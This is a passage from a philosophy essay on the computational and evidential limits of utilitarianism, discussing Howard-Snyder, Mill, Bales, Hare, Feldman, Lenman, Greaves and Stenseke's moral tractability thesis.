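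Howard-Snyder objects that this reduces the theory to a huge list of unrelated duties. Frances must move a pawn, someone else must check their email and a third person must take two steps to the left. Andrić answers that the general formula explains why each duty is on the list, but is not a further duty. Similarly, a doctor may have a duty to give a patient the contents of the third bottle because it contains the antidote, even if the doctor can't tell which bottle contains it. This removes the conflict with "ought implies can", but Frances still does not know which moves to make, as Andrić accepts.

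Qizilbash (1999), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment*, also thinks that Howard-Snyder underrates the version of the theory that covers only acts people can perform. But he believes that other arguments from "ought implies can" discredit even this version and raise problems for a subjective version based on what the agent believes or could find out.

The chess argument may also prove too much. The philosopher Andrew Cortens pointed out to Howard-Snyder that people who don't know the correct moral theory may not know how to do what they ought. By her reasoning, they would be unable to do it, so it would not be what they ought to do. She replies that people can usually work out what they ought to do without knowing the theory behind it, and that an earnest attempt nearly always makes success more likely. She now says that ability requires only that trying would significantly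 raise the chance of success, not that it would make success very likely. But if years of study raised Frances's chance of beating Karpov from one in a billion to one in a million, her chance would be a thousand times greater and she still couldn't beat him. Howard-Snyder needs a standard that Frances fails and that people unsure about morality usually meet.

### The defence that utilitarianism is a criterion

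The main defence is that utilitarianism is a criterion of rightness and need not also serve as a decision procedure. Mill makes an early, more limited version of this point in *Utilitarianism* (1863). His opponents objected that people have no time to calculate an act's effects on general happiness before acting. Mill replies that navigation is still based on astronomy, even though sailors have no time to calculate the Nautical Almanack, a book of tables that predict the positions of the sun, moon and stars. They "go to sea with it ready calculated". Likewise, people already have rules about matters such as murder and theft, which humanity has learned from the whole of its past experience.

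An almanac saves work because one calculation of the moon's position on a given night serves every ship. Agents in the simulation by Stenseke and Balkenius saved effort in the same way by storing rules. But almanac makers have a precise theory and can check their predictions against the sky. Nobody arrived at the rule against lying by computing total welfare under every alternative, and nobody can observe those totals to check the rule. Mill's comparison of moral rules to an almanac explains why people need not calculate when they act, but it doesn't show that anyone has ever done the calculation.

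On Bales's view, the criterion can be true without anyone computing its verdicts. A metal is gold because its atoms have 79 protons, and this was true long before anyone could count protons. In the same way, Frances's winning moves can be the right ones even if nobody ever finds them.

Richard Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), explains how such a criterion could still affect ordinary life. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagines an archangel with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, who could use critical thinking for every decision, whereas humans need both levels. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls views of this kind indirect utilitarianism.

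### Choosing the rules

Hare's critical level is itself an optimisation problem. Suppose a hospital is choosing rules for when doctors may reveal a patient's secrets, based on five yes-or-no facts. There are 32 kinds of situation and two possible responses to each, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sets of rules. If doctors reveal secrets in some situations, patients may stop confiding in them in others, so the hospital has to evaluate sets of rules as wholes, as the council had to with the clinic and the bus route. If the response in one kind of situation had no effect on the others, the hospital could evaluate each situation separately and would need only 64 forecasts. With 30 relevant facts, the number of possible sets of rules has more than 300 million digits.

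A rule for choosing rules would only move the problem back a step, because someone would have to choose that rule too. The regress stops if people don't have to find the best rules. Mill thought the accepted rules could be improved indefinitely. A hospital, for example, can compare its current rule with one alternative without searching through billions of possible rules. This makes two-level utilitarianism usable, though nobody can say how far the resulting rules are from the best.

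People want a moral theory to explain what makes acts right and to help them decide what to do. A criterion that never guided anyone would do only the first. Qizilbash, who credits the issue to the philosopher James Griffin, suggests that a theory that ignores human weakness is also unlikely to give a plausible criterion of right and wrong human action. If so, the criterion and the decision procedure are harder to separate than Bales supposed.

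But a criterion can provide some guidance even when nobody can compute its exact verdicts. Suppose that under one theory the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, and under another it is the one that produces the least. Neither theory could guide people who had no evidence about consequences. A nurse, however, knows that morphine relieves pain, so the two theories have opposite implications for how she should treat a patient in agony. She can use this knowledge without proving that giving morphine is better than every other possible act.

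The defence is less useful to Alexander because he presents his ordered axioms as a form of algorithm. Bales's distinction could protect the axioms as a criterion, but they fail as a procedure if nobody can carry them out.

### Does expected utility make the theory practical?

Some utilitarians answer the practical objection by replacing actual utility with expected utility. Others keep actual utility as the criterion and use expected utility in the decision procedure. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that neither change helps. He uses Frank Jackson's example, in which Dr Jill can treat her patient John with one of three drugs. She knows that one of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she doesn't know which.

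| Choice | Utility, as far as Jill knows | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| Drug B | 75 for certain (a cure with side effects) | 75 |
| Drug C | 100 or −100, equally likely | 0 |
| No treatment | −50 for certain | −50 |

If actual utility determines what is right, Jill ought to prescribe whichever of A and C is the cure. If expected utility does, she ought to prescribe B, even though she knows it is not the best drug.

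The calculation is easy here because the example supplies the options and all the numbers. Feldman writes out the full procedure, which starts with a list of every available alternative. A real doctor could not complete even that step. Feldman found at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, and pairs alone give about 288 million combinations.

The outcomes are harder to deal with, because Feldman takes each one to be a complete way the world might go after the act. In one of his examples, the patient feels so much better after treatment that he and his wife conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Jill has no idea how valuable or probable this outcome is. Asking for her personal opinion instead doesn't help, because she has never thought about most of the possible outcomes. Feldman calls the task "double-daunting" because expected utility requires a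 value and a probability for every possible outcome of each alternative, while actual utility requires only one value for each alternative.

He adds that the patient would be dead and buried before Jill finished the arithmetic. That is true if she works by hand, but a computer could do it in about a second, since a million alternatives with a thousand outcomes each require only a billion multiplications. The difficulty is supplying the two billion values and probabilities.

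J. J. C. Smart, an Australian utilitarian, accepted that people often can't assign numerical probabilities, but thought they could rely on imprecise methods and perhaps toss a penny when those fail. Feldman replies that if guessing is acceptable, people might as well guess which act has the highest actual utility. But the two kinds of guess can lead to different acts. If Jill guesses which drug is best, she will choose A or C, and John has an even chance of dying. If she roughly estimates expected utility, she will choose B. She doesn't need exact probabilities, because B has the highest expected utility as long as A and C each carry more than a one in eight risk of death. Feldman is right that nobody can carry out the full procedure, but a rough version can still save John's life.

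Feldman rejects the view, suggested by others, that people who maximise expected utility are at least free from blame. He argues that people can be blameworthy when they maximise it and blameless when they don't. In one example, a doctor who has been drinking gives up on his calculations and hands over the first bottle he finds. This happens to maximise expected utility, but he still deserves blame. In another, a doctor checks her figures twice but is blameless when she prescribes the wrong drug, because a burst of solar radiation has affected her calculator. Feldman thinks the best way to avoid blame depends on the circumstances. People may do well to ask an expert, follow conventional morality or toss a coin, and occasionally they should calculate.

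### Missing computation and missing evidence

The chess game and the safe are difficult for different reasons. A computer with unlimited power could find the optimal chess strategy that Zermelo proved to exist, but no amount of computation would reveal the safe's combination to someone with no clues.

| Task | What is missing | Would unlimited computing power be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Play chess perfectly | computation | yes |
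| Find the best combination of 100 projects, given a formula for their value | computation | yes |
| Open the safe at the first attempt | evidence | no |
| Foresee how an act will affect people in a thousand years | mostly evidence | no |

Frances may lack both. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, she would also need to know what mistakes Karpov would make.

James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) concerns missing evidence. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman out of compassion, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Many ordinary acts could have consequences on this scale, because they can affect when people meet and conceive children, and so who is born. Those children have children too, so the differences need not fade with time. Lenman concludes that the visible consequences of an act are a tiny part of the total, and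 that people have no idea which of their acts will turn out best.

The bandit would need detailed information about everyone whose life the woman and her descendants might affect, and even small errors in it could change who is born. If an error doubled every generation, it would be more than a thousand times larger after ten generations and more than a million times larger after twenty. A faster computer would not help him, because even a perfect calculation from slightly wrong data would predict the wrong descendants.

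*The Cluelessness Objection*, in the online textbook *Utilitarianism.net*, describes expected value as the natural reply to that objection. If saving a life is as likely to cause distant disasters as to prevent them, the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation and the visible benefit remains. Even so, the chance of identifying the best act can be very low. Suppose the unforeseeable difference between two acts follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation 1,000 times the size of the visible difference. The act with the better visible effects then has a 50.04 per cent chance of being better overall, but its expected value is still higher by the full visible difference.

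In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts this reply for simple cases. For any distant disaster that helping a stranger across the road might cause, it is equally plausible that not helping would cause a similar one. In complex cases, people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions, and these reasons are not symmetrical in this way. For example, saving children's lives may change the size of a country's population, which could help or harm later generations. Greaves thinks people may be clueless even about the expected value of such acts.

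Suppose a donation has a visible benefit of 10 and a later effect of either 100 or −100. If the chance of the good effect is *p*, the expected value is 10 + 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 90. The donation is worth making if *p* is above 0.45. If the evidence shows only that *p* is between 0.4 and 0.5, the expected value is between −10 and 10. A computer can calculate this range instantly but can't narrow it without more evidence.

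This is a particular problem for Alexander's first filter. If the donation affects future suffering, and the evidence doesn't show whether expected suffering will rise or fall, the filter doesn't settle whether to donate. The later axioms don't help either, since there is no reason to think the two options tie on suffering.

### The moral tractability thesis

Stenseke proposes a moral tractability thesis, which states that moral behaviour, moral problem-solving and moral cognition "are constrained by computational tractability", given a reasonable model of human moral cognition. The thesis also requires that the problems a moral theory poses be "tractable with regard to the resources of an agent following the theory", to the extent that the theory is meant to guide action in a meaningful way. He describes this as the computational counterpart of "ought implies can".

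In its more formal version, the thesis allows work that grows exponentially with the size of a small part of the input. Suppose a council has 1,000 possible reforms, their effects on total welfare are known, and only ten of them interact. A classical utilitarian can check all 1,024 combinations of those ten and judge the other 990 one at a time. This takes about 2,000 evaluations, which the thesis would permit. If all 1,000 reforms could interact in arbitrary ways, the thesis would exclude a theory that required the council to find the best combination. It would also exclude a requirement to make exact forecasts with arbitrary Bayesian networks. Alexander's filters would pass when someone supplies a short table of outcomes, but not as a general method of choosing among combinations of reforms.

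Stenseke also hopes to exclude "self-effacing" theories as guides to action. A theory is self-effacing if people would achieve its goals better by following some other theory, and his example is act utilitarianism. But a self-effacing theory can be easy to compute. If a shopkeeper knows exactly when cheating would increase total welfare, the calculation is simple, but customers who learn of his policy may stop trusting him. A theory can also be intractable without being self-effacing, if people would achieve its goals best by trying to approximate its verdicts.

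Tractability is also a poor measure of what a particular person can do. Nobody could add up the welfare of 8 billion people by hand, even though the method is tractable. Trying every combination of projects is an exponential method, but a clerk could check all 31 combinations of five projects in a morning. Stenseke partly addresses this by referring to the agent's resources, so the same procedure might be acceptable for a computer and unacceptable for a person. He counts time, memory and knowledge among these resources, so a strict reading would also exclude procedures that require evidence nobody has.

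That is reasonable for a procedure but strange for a criterion of rightness. If the council buys a faster computer, it may be able to find a better plan, but the computer doesn't make that plan better for the residents. Stenseke's qualification about guiding action allows for this distinction. Someone can accept the thesis and still agree with Bales, as long as they don't present an intractable criterion as a procedure. Alexander presents his axioms as a procedure, so the thesis applies to them.

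The thesis is more helpful for deciding whom to blame. If an agent made a harmful choice, Stenseke would ask whether the problem was manageable and whether the agent lacked time, memory or information. If the problem was manageable and the agent lacked none of these, we have grounds to hold the agent responsible. Feldman's careful doctor would escape blame because she could not have known that her calculator was faulty.

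Stenseke suggests that, for any given set of resources, some theory of how to act would produce the most moral value, but this doesn't give anyone a way to find it. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs that are just 1,000 bits long, so finding the best one is difficult in the same way as finding Hare's best rules. To say that one program produces more moral value than another, Stenseke also needs a standard of value that doesn't depend on what either program can compute.
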